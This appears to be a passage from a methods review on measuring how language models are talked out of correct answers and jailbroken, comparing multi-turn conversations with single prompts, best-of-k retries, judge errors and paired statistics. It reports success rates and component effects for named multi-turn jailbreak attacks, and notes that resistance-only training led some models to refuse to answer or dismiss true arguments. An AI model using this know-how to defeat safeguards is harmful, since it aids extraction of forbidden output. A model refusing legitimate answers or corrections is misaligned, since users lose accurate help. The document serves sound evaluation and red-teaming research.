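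Raters agree less when they must decide how far a model has given way. In *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), two people judged whether a model had held its position or capitulated, and their agreement reached a kappa of only 0.40. The judge model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. Most disagreements were about partial capitulation. The kappa of 0.40 is imprecise because it is based on just 30 replies.

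*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reports a larger check with similar results. Raters used four categories to label what happened to a model's claim after a user disagreed. Two people reached a kappa of 0.54, and the judge model reached 0.52 with one of them. On replies where the two people agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, or 85.2% when the researchers reduced the categories to keeping or dropping the claim. Cai's judge had a harder task than this two-way choice, because persuasion and compliance both involve dropping the right answer and differ only in how the reply presents the wrong one.

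Raters also disagree about whether a message is persuasive. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of people agreed 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive, compared with 50% by chance. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether a message would change their minds. Their agreement with each other ranged from a kappa of 0.19 to 0.55, and their agreement with people was lower. A judge may therefore rate a message as persuasive when it fails to persuade the target model, or as unpersuasive when it succeeds.

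### Resisting and accepting

A model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score on every test of resistance, but no one could correct its mistakes. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues showed in 2024 that such a score can be misleading. They had two small models debate trivia questions and generated several alternative replies at each point. They scored each reply by how many correct answers it and its continuations contained, then trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply. They trained one version only on cases where resisting was right, one only on cases where accepting was right, and one on an equal mix.

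The table shows results for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three runs. The first column of results comes from Farm's logical arguments. The others come from a test in which half the conversations challenge a right answer and half correct a wrong one.

| Training | Misled in Farm | Right answers kept | Corrections accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
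| Resisting only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Training the model only to resist persuasion gave the best results on Farm but the worst on the balanced test, where the model kept slightly fewer right answers than before training. A likely reason is that in some runs it learned to refuse to answer at all.

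The balanced test also exposes models that follow a simple rule. A model that never changed its answer would score 50% overall, as would one that always adopted the other side's answer. Without training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.2% and Mistral-7B 45.4%, both below what either rule would score. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues write that mixed training consistently improved both skills, but Mistral accepted fewer corrections after it (59.2%) than before (65.6%).

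The researchers also examined how Llama-3.1-8B decided when to switch after the mixed training. The probabilities that the model gave to its own answer and to the alternative predicted its decision with 96% accuracy. The model had apparently learned to adopt whichever answer it found more plausible. This is closer to assessing the answers than to deferring, but it helps an attacker who chooses a plausible falsehood such as Sydney. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model changed its belief or only said that it agreed.

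Tan and colleagues' resistance-only training had the same side effect in 2025, and the training examples in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* suggest how it can arise. In one example, someone argues that the Golden State Warriors aren't from San Francisco and gives an accurate history of the basketball team's moves and names. The training rewards a reply that dismisses this as a rhetorical technique and maintains the original answer. A model trained this way may learn to reject any argument that comes after its answer, even one made of true statements.

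On arithmetic problems, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the calculation under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. A flip rate that counts every change would treat these alike. They also found that a derivation planted in the transcript could lead a model to keep a wrong answer as well as a right one, so the written reasoning a model stands by may be bad.

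### Axioms that hold in one system and fail in another

Familiar rules of logic and mathematics have other real exceptions besides matrix multiplication, which one of the GoodLiar passages mentions. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in either order, but this fails for the infinite ordinal numbers, where 1 + ω equals ω and ω + 1 does not. In arithmetic modulo 3, which has only the numbers 0, 1 and 2, 2 + 2 equals 1. The principle that everything equals itself has an exception of sorts in standard computer arithmetic, where the special value "not a number" doesn't equal itself.

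A model that mentions real exceptions to an axiom has not rejected the axiom in the system where people normally use it. But Kim and Cho's self-contradiction rate counts any trial in which the model stops affirming the axiom, and Sokol and colleagues count suspended judgment as a failure. Under either rule, a model that learns of a real exception can get the same score as one that has accepted a falsehood.

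The tester can avoid much of this by naming the system, for example by asking whether A + B always equals B + A for whole numbers. A model that answers no is wrong. An attacker may still use a real exception to cause such a mistake, by getting the model to agree that 2 + 2 isn't 4 in every system and then dropping "in every system". The tester therefore needs to ask about ordinary arithmetic again after the concession, with the attack still in the conversation.

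## How should a fair comparison be designed?

In a fair comparison, both attacks use the same questions, budget and scoring rule, and only the feature under test differs. The purpose of the comparison determines what else must stay the same. For example, a test that uses the same arguments in both attacks can show what the conversation history adds, but not which attacker would do better if each could write its own arguments.

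### Choose the question before the attacks

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack success rates to the results of medical trials. If more patients survive two years on a new treatment than survive three years on the old one, that doesn't show the new treatment is better. The researchers found the same kind of mismatch in published work on jailbreaks. One study reported 89% success for its own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for an established method. The established method got one reply per request, while the new one could pick the best of 392. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The two rates measured different things, so more data wouldn't have made them comparable.

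For persuasion attacks, a tester could be asking any of three questions:

1. Does the conversation history help when the arguments are fixed? This is a question about how the target model works, and it requires the same text in both formats.
2. Does one conversation beat the same number of fresh attempts? An attacker with four messages to spend would want to know this, and the messages may differ between the formats.
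3. Which attacker does best overall? Each attacker may use any method within a shared budget. The result is a ranking of complete attackers, which doesn't explain why one of them won.

One benchmark can cover all three, but the tester should name the main question before collecting data. Otherwise the tester may be tempted to report whichever comparison produced the largest gap.

### Seven arms

Each version of the treatment is one arm of the experiment, and each run starts in a new conversation. The table shows the arms for a question about the capital of Australia, with a budget of four calls (requests to the target model).

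| Arm | What the target model receives | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral repetition | The question four times, or neutral text as long as the attack followed by the question | 4 |
| One message | One argument for Sydney and the question | 1 |
| All arguments in one message | Four arguments for Sydney and the question | 1 |
| Fresh attempts | Four self-contained messages in four conversations, each written after the attacker has read the earlier replies | 4 |
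| Scripted conversation | The same four arguments, one per turn, written in advance | 4 |
| Adaptive conversation | Four turns, each written after the attacker has read the last reply | 4 |
| Truthful correction | True evidence on a question that the model gets wrong, as one message and as a conversation | 1 or 4 |

To find out what effect the conversation history has, the tester compares the scripted conversation with the single message that contains all four arguments. The words and their order are the same, so any difference comes from the breaks between turns or the target model's replies. Gibbs and colleagues built such pairs for jailbreaks by splitting single prompts into several turns, and *M2S* built them by condensing conversations into single prompts. If the two formats give different results, the tester can replace each of the target model's earlier replies with a neutral "I see"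 and run the last turn again. If the difference disappears, it came from the replies.

Comparing a single message containing one argument with a single message containing four shows the effect of adding arguments without adding turns. Comparing the scripted conversation with the adaptive one shows how much the attacker gains by responding to the target model. Part of that gain may come from better arguments, since the adaptive attacker writes its own.

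The attacker can read every reply in both the adaptive conversation and the fresh attempts, but the target model can see the earlier exchanges only in the conversation. Comparing the two tests whether a conversation is more effective than an equal number of fresh attempts. Cai's memory-wiping test included only the fresh attempts.

Neutral repetition shows how often the answer changes without an attack. Its messages must not hint that Canberra is wrong, because even "are you sure?" is a form of pressure. Truthful corrections show whether a model that resists false claims would also reject true ones. For this arm, the tester needs questions the model reliably gets wrong and true arguments of the same type and length as the false ones.

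Every attack should end with the same question in the same words. No attack should begin with that question, because the multi-turn conversation would then include the target model's own correct answer, which the single prompt would lack. The tester can check in separate conversations that the model knows the answer, and can add an arm that opens with the model's correct answer to measure how much that changes the results. The attacker should also state the false claim equally firmly in every arm, since in Kim and Khashabi's experiment a firm statement changed far more answers than a tentative one.

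### An existing design that holds the parts fixed

*MT-JailBench* applies this approach to multi-turn jailbreaks. It divides an attack into five parts: the judge that scores the replies, the overall strategy, the method of writing prompts, the method of revising failed ones, and the rule for when to continue, retry, restart or stop. The researchers rebuilt five published attacks from these parts and ran them on 159 forbidden requests. Qwen2.5-32B wrote the prompts for all five, and GPT-4o judged the replies.

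They ran each attack under two budgets. The larger one allowed up to 50 exchanges with the target model and stayed close to each attack's original settings. The smaller one allowed at most ten exchanges and no restarts. They also scored success in two ways, with either the attack's own judging instructions or a stricter rule that required a success under each of three different sets of instructions. The table shows the success rates against GPT-4o.

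| Attack | 50 exchanges, own judge | 10 exchanges, own judge | 50 exchanges, all three judges | 10 exchanges, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 80.5% | 49.1% | 44.7% |
| X-Teaming | 87.9% | 71.7% | 72.6% | 59.8% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 86.8% | 79.3% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 79.3% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 30.8% | 43.4% | 19.5% |

Crescendo ranks fourth in the first column and first in the last, although the attack and the model are the same. ActorBreaker lost the most from the smaller budget, probably because it normally restarts with a new approach after a failure. Foot-in-the-Door lost the most from the stricter scoring, perhaps partly because its own judge is lenient. The attack stops when that judge records a success, so it doesn't go on to seek the fuller reply that the other judges require.

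Crescendo's success rate under its own judge rose by five percentage points, or eight of the 159 requests, when its budget shrank. A smaller budget is unlikely to help an attack, so the rise is probably due to chance, which suggests that chance alone can move such figures by about this much.

The researchers then started from Crescendo and swapped in parts from the other attacks one at a time. Changing how the attack wrote prompts made the largest difference, while changing how it revised and retried made moderate differences. They also compared two sources of variety over up to 15 runs. X-Teaming's prompt writer followed a different planned strategy in each run, while Crescendo's followed one strategy and varied only through random sampling. Crescendo's success rose faster at first, but the two ended up about level. Repeated sampling from one strategy can therefore match planned variety,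 so any test of an elaborate attack should include it as a comparison.

An attack that combined Crescendo's prompt writing with X-Teaming's revising and retrying beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 target models. Plain Crescendo did better on the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. A component that helps an attack on most models can therefore hurt it on some, so testers should repeat each comparison on several target models.

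*MT-JailBench* doesn't test single prompts, so it doesn't show whether conversations are more effective. It also concerns forbidden output, which can't be checked against an answer key. Its method of separating an attack into parts would also work for factual questions, where an answer key would replace most of the judging.

### Why best-of-k has to be measured

Suppose a single attempt flips the model's answers to 30% of the questions on average. If every question has the same 30% chance, eight independent attempts will flip 94% of the answers (1 − 0.7⁸). But if half the questions have a 60% chance and the other half have none, eight attempts will flip only 50% (0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁸)). The single-attempt rate is 30% in both cases, so it isn't enough to calculate the best-of-eight rate.

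Actual jailbreak results resemble the uneven case. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that some forbidden requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for uneven chances by assuming that they follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. For a large number of tries k, this gives

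best-of-k ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α).

α and β set the shape of the curve, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. When α is small, many requests have a chance of success close to zero, so the success rate rises slowly with extra tries. Feng and colleagues used 100 tries per request to predict success over 1,000 tries. Their average error was less than two percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method.

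The formula doesn't fit every set of results. *Depth, Not Breadth* had to add a separate group for requests with no chance of success, and *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that success follows a clean power law (growth governed by a fixed power of k, as in the formula). A benchmark with a limit of four or eight tries doesn't need to extrapolate. The tester can run, say, 20 fresh attempts per question and calculate how often a random eight of them would include a success. If c of n attempts succeed, the share of random sets of k attempts that include a success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. If two of the 20 attempts succeed, the best-of-eight success rate for that question is 65%.

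Extra tries may explain some large multi-turn results. *AutoAdv* (2025), an automated jailbreak method, succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% with a single turn. The paper attributes the difference to the attacker's ability to adapt and steer the conversation. But if every request had the same 35% chance of success on each try, five independent single-turn attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). That figure would be lower if some requests were harder than others, so the conversation may well have helped, but showing this would require also testing five independent single-turn attempts per request.

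A neutral prompt used as a baseline should be repeated as many times as the attack is tried, because repetition alone can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B 160 forbidden requests, unaltered, 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply was judged harmful. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% on this model, also over about 50 tries, but with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues note that some of the requests were harmless to begin with, which raises both figures. The equivalent test for factual answers is to ask for the capital of Australia 50 times and check whether "Sydney" ever appears.

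All arms should also run at the same temperature. In another of their tests, success on a single try stayed at about 20% at most temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the temperature rose. Raising the temperature made some requests less likely to succeed but gave others a small chance they hadn't had before, and a request with a small chance on each try is much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

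### Decide in advance which answer counts

A model that gives a wrong answer 3% of the time by chance has a 46% chance of giving at least one wrong answer in 20 independent checks (1 − 0.97²⁰). If a tester checks the answer after every turn of a 20-turn conversation and counts any wrong answer as a success, an attacker who sent only blank messages could succeed 46% of the time. Checks within one conversation aren't fully independent, so the true rate would probably be lower, but it could still exceed the effect under study.

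For the comparison with fixed arguments, only the answer after the last message should count. To see when the answer changes, the tester can also ask the question after each turn in a copy of the conversation and report those answers separately. The tester should state beforehand how to treat a refusal, a "don't know" and a reply that names both cities.

A fair comparison gives both formats four checks, stops at the first false answer, and runs neutral repetition with four checks as well. Scoring only the last answer doesn't work for fresh attempts, because the last of four is no more important than the others and an attacker would stop at the first one that worked. In a stricter version, the tester sends the successful message again in a new conversation, or resubmits the successful transcript, and counts only the second answer, which would exclude most chance successes.

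### Calls, tokens and practice

In their jailbreak tests, He et al. gave each multi-turn method one conversation of at most five turns per request and adjusted the single-turn methods to make roughly as many calls. PAIR, for example, could query the target model up to five times. Matching calls is sensible, but methods that make the same number of calls can still use different amounts of text.

Suppose each argument takes 200 tokens and each reply 100. Four fresh attempts with one argument each use 800 input tokens in total. A four-turn conversation uses 2,600 (200 + 500 + 800 + 1,100), because each call repeats everything before it. A single message with all four arguments uses 800 in one call. No choice of lengths will match these three attacks on calls, tokens and arguments at once, so the tester has to match one quantity and report the others.

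When a conversation is compared with fresh attempts, the natural choice is to give both sides the same number of calls to the target model. Each fresh message should also be allowed as much text as the attacker writes in the whole conversation, so that the single-prompt attacker can make a full case in each of its four attempts. If each attempt were limited to one argument, the target model would never see four arguments together, as it does by the last turn of the conversation.

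Every call to the target model must count towards the budget. When *MT-JailBench* swapped parts between attacks, it removed Foot-in-the-Door's refusal check because the check queried the target model outside the framework. Chain of Attack has a similar step, which gets a reply without the conversation history to judge whether the accumulated context is helping. This step is a small version of the history comparison, and it also requires an extra call.

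The same attacker model should write the messages in every arm, with equally detailed instructions. If the attacker has trained or practised, the tester should give both formats the same amount of practice against the target model and report that amount separately.

### Choosing the questions and the attacks

Even repeated screening keeps some questions that the model sometimes gets wrong. If the tester asks each question ten times in new conversations and keeps only those the model gets right every time, a question with a 5% error rate still has about a 60% chance of passing. The baseline must therefore come from new runs of the neutral arm, not from the screening answers, which the tester selected for being right.

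On multiple-choice questions, the screening should also vary the order of the options. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) measures how often answers change when only that order changes. In one of its methods, the model answers without seeing the options, and a program then matches its answer to the closest one, so the order can't affect the result. An open question about Australia's capital also avoids order effects.

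Repeated runs are useful in the attack arms too. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) separates the noise from a model answering the same question differently each time from the noise due to the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only the first kind, but in the benchmarks Wang studied, that kind was usually larger when two models answered the same questions. On a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the smallest statistically significant difference was about 11 points when two models were tested separately with one answer per problem. It fell to 8 points when the models were compared problem by problem, and to between 2 and 4 when their answers were also averaged. Wang compared models rather than attacks, so the gain here could differ.

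The tester should also choose the attacks, including the false evidence, its order and the attacker's instructions, on one set of questions and score them on a separate set. Kim and Cho instead selected GoodLiar's lies on the same questions they used to score them. Each arm should also get the same number of candidate attacks. A tester who picks the best of 50 scripts for the conversation should pick the best of 50 long messages too.

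Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) show in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* how much an attack's success rate can depend on its settings. They ran PAIR against Mistral-7B with three sets of attacker instructions and one, two or three rounds of revision. The best of these nine settings succeeded on 69% of requests, while the average was 39.7%. Part of the gap arises because the average includes settings with only one round. The three settings with three rounds averaged 59%. They advise researchers to report the average as well as the best setting. A comparison of conversations with single prompts should do the same, so that readers can see whether conversations win only when both formats use their best settings, or only on average.

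### Judges that err differently on each attack

A judge can create a difference between two attacks even if its overall accuracy is good. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems.

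The same could happen with two attacks on one model. Suppose that both attacks actually flip 30% of the answers, and the judge detects 95% of those flips. After a single message, the judge wrongly counts 2% of the unchanged answers as flips. After a conversation, it wrongly counts 12% of them, because the model is more likely to discuss Sydney before settling on Canberra. The measured flip rates would be 30% and 37%, and the difference would come entirely from the judge's errors.

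The simplest protection against judge errors is to ask for a final answer of one or two words that a program can compare with the answer key. If a judge is necessary, the tester should give it only the final question and reply, to hide which attack came before. People should label a sample of replies from every arm without knowing which arm each came from, and the tester should report the judge's errors separately for each arm. This check matters even more when the labels distinguish persuasion from compliance.

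### A test that uses the pairs

Suppose that 200 questions pass the screening and each goes through one conversation and one single-prompt attack. The table shows an invented result.

| | Single prompt flips the answer | Single prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation flips the answer | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| Conversation fails | 14 | 110 | 124 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The conversation flips 38% of the answers and the single prompt flips 30%. The 46 answers that both attacks flip and the 110 that neither flips provide no evidence about which attack is stronger. Of the remaining 44, the conversation alone flips 30 and the single prompt alone flips 14. If the attacks were equally strong, each of these 44 answers would be equally likely to flip under either one, and a split at least this uneven would occur with a probability of about 0.02. This is McNemar's exact test, which *A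 Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) uses in the same way to compare language models.

A test that ignored the pairing and treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 200 questions would give a p-value of about 0.09, so the same data would look inconclusive. When a result is close to the significance threshold, the choice between the exact and approximate versions of the paired test also matters. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The usual approximation gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054, which fall on either side of the conventional 0.05 threshold.

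A low probability doesn't make the estimate precise. The 95% confidence interval for the 8-point difference runs from roughly 1.6 to 14.4 points. The tester can plan for this with Kotawala's formula for the number of questions,

N* = ((z₁ + z₂) × σ / δ)².

In this formula, δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₁ + z₂ is about 2.80. If the attacks have different outcomes on 22% of questions, as they do here, detecting an 8-point difference requires about 260 questions and a 5-point difference about 680. Small tests can't establish much, since even a five-to-one split, which would fit Gibbs and colleagues' results for Claude 3 Opus, gives a p-value of 0.22 in the exact test.

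Testing several contrasts makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. The Holm correction allows for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. If the 8-point difference were the strongest of three planned contrasts, its p-value would rise from 0.023 to 0.068, above the usual limit of 0.05. This is a reason to name one main question at the start.

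The test also assumes that the questions are independent. A model's answers to 50 questions about capital cities may all change together if the same style of forged notice works on each of them, and those questions would then provide less information than 50 unrelated ones. When Kotawala accounted for grouping by subject on a large exam benchmark, the number of adjacent pairs among the top ten models that the data couldn't reliably separate rose from four of nine to six. A factual benchmark should therefore include many kinds of fact, and its analysis should account for the grouping.

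McNemar's test takes one result per question from each attack. If each attack is run several times on every question, the tester can average its results for each question and use a paired bootstrap. This method resamples the questions thousands of times, keeping both attacks' results on a question together, to estimate how much the average difference between the attacks varies.

### Real attackers don't keep to a budget

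One objection is that equal budgets are artificial. An attacker who wants a false answer will use whatever works and retry as often as necessary, without stopping at four calls. Feng and colleagues argue that success over many attempts is the better measure of real risk, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts.

The objection is right about the third question, where the aim is to find the strongest attacker. The tester should still record the resources each attack uses, because almost any attack looks strong with enough tries. The tester should therefore report success over a range of budgets as well as at the one fixed in advance. Conversations can also be retried, so 16 calls could cover 16 single-prompt attempts or four conversations of four turns.

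Which type of attack ranks higher can depend on the budget. Suppose a fresh attempt has a 40% chance of success on half the questions and no chance on the rest, while a four-turn conversation has a 38% chance on every question.

| Calls | Fresh attempts | Four-turn conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 38% |
| 8 | 49% | 62% |
| 16 | 50% | 85% |

A tester would conclude that fresh attempts are better if the test stopped at four calls, but worse if it stopped at 16. Feng and colleagues observed a similar reversal between two jailbreak methods on GPT-4.1-mini. Prompts from the trained attack model ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first try, but simple random changes to the text of a request had overtaken them by the fifteenth.

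An attack also uses resources that a count of calls leaves out, such as the attacker's own tokens, practice before the test and human work. *M2S* notes that human-led conversations take a lot of labour and time. A method that flips slightly fewer answers with a hundredth of the resources may be more dangerous in practice.

Maple and colleagues also propose measuring the share of requests on which at least one setting succeeds, since an attacker can use whatever works. After one round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, the three sets of instructions succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and at least one succeeded on 48%. Maple and colleagues conclude that different instructions work on different requests. But three independent tries at those rates would succeed at least once on 49% of requests, so the 48% could come simply from having three chances. Running the best set three times would help distinguish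 these explanations with the same number of runs.

Many people who talk a model out of a right answer are honestly mistaken, not attackers. A user who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will probably argue in only one conversation and stop when the model agrees. For that user, the relevant rate is how often the model gives up the right answer in a single conversation, even if a determined attacker could try many times.
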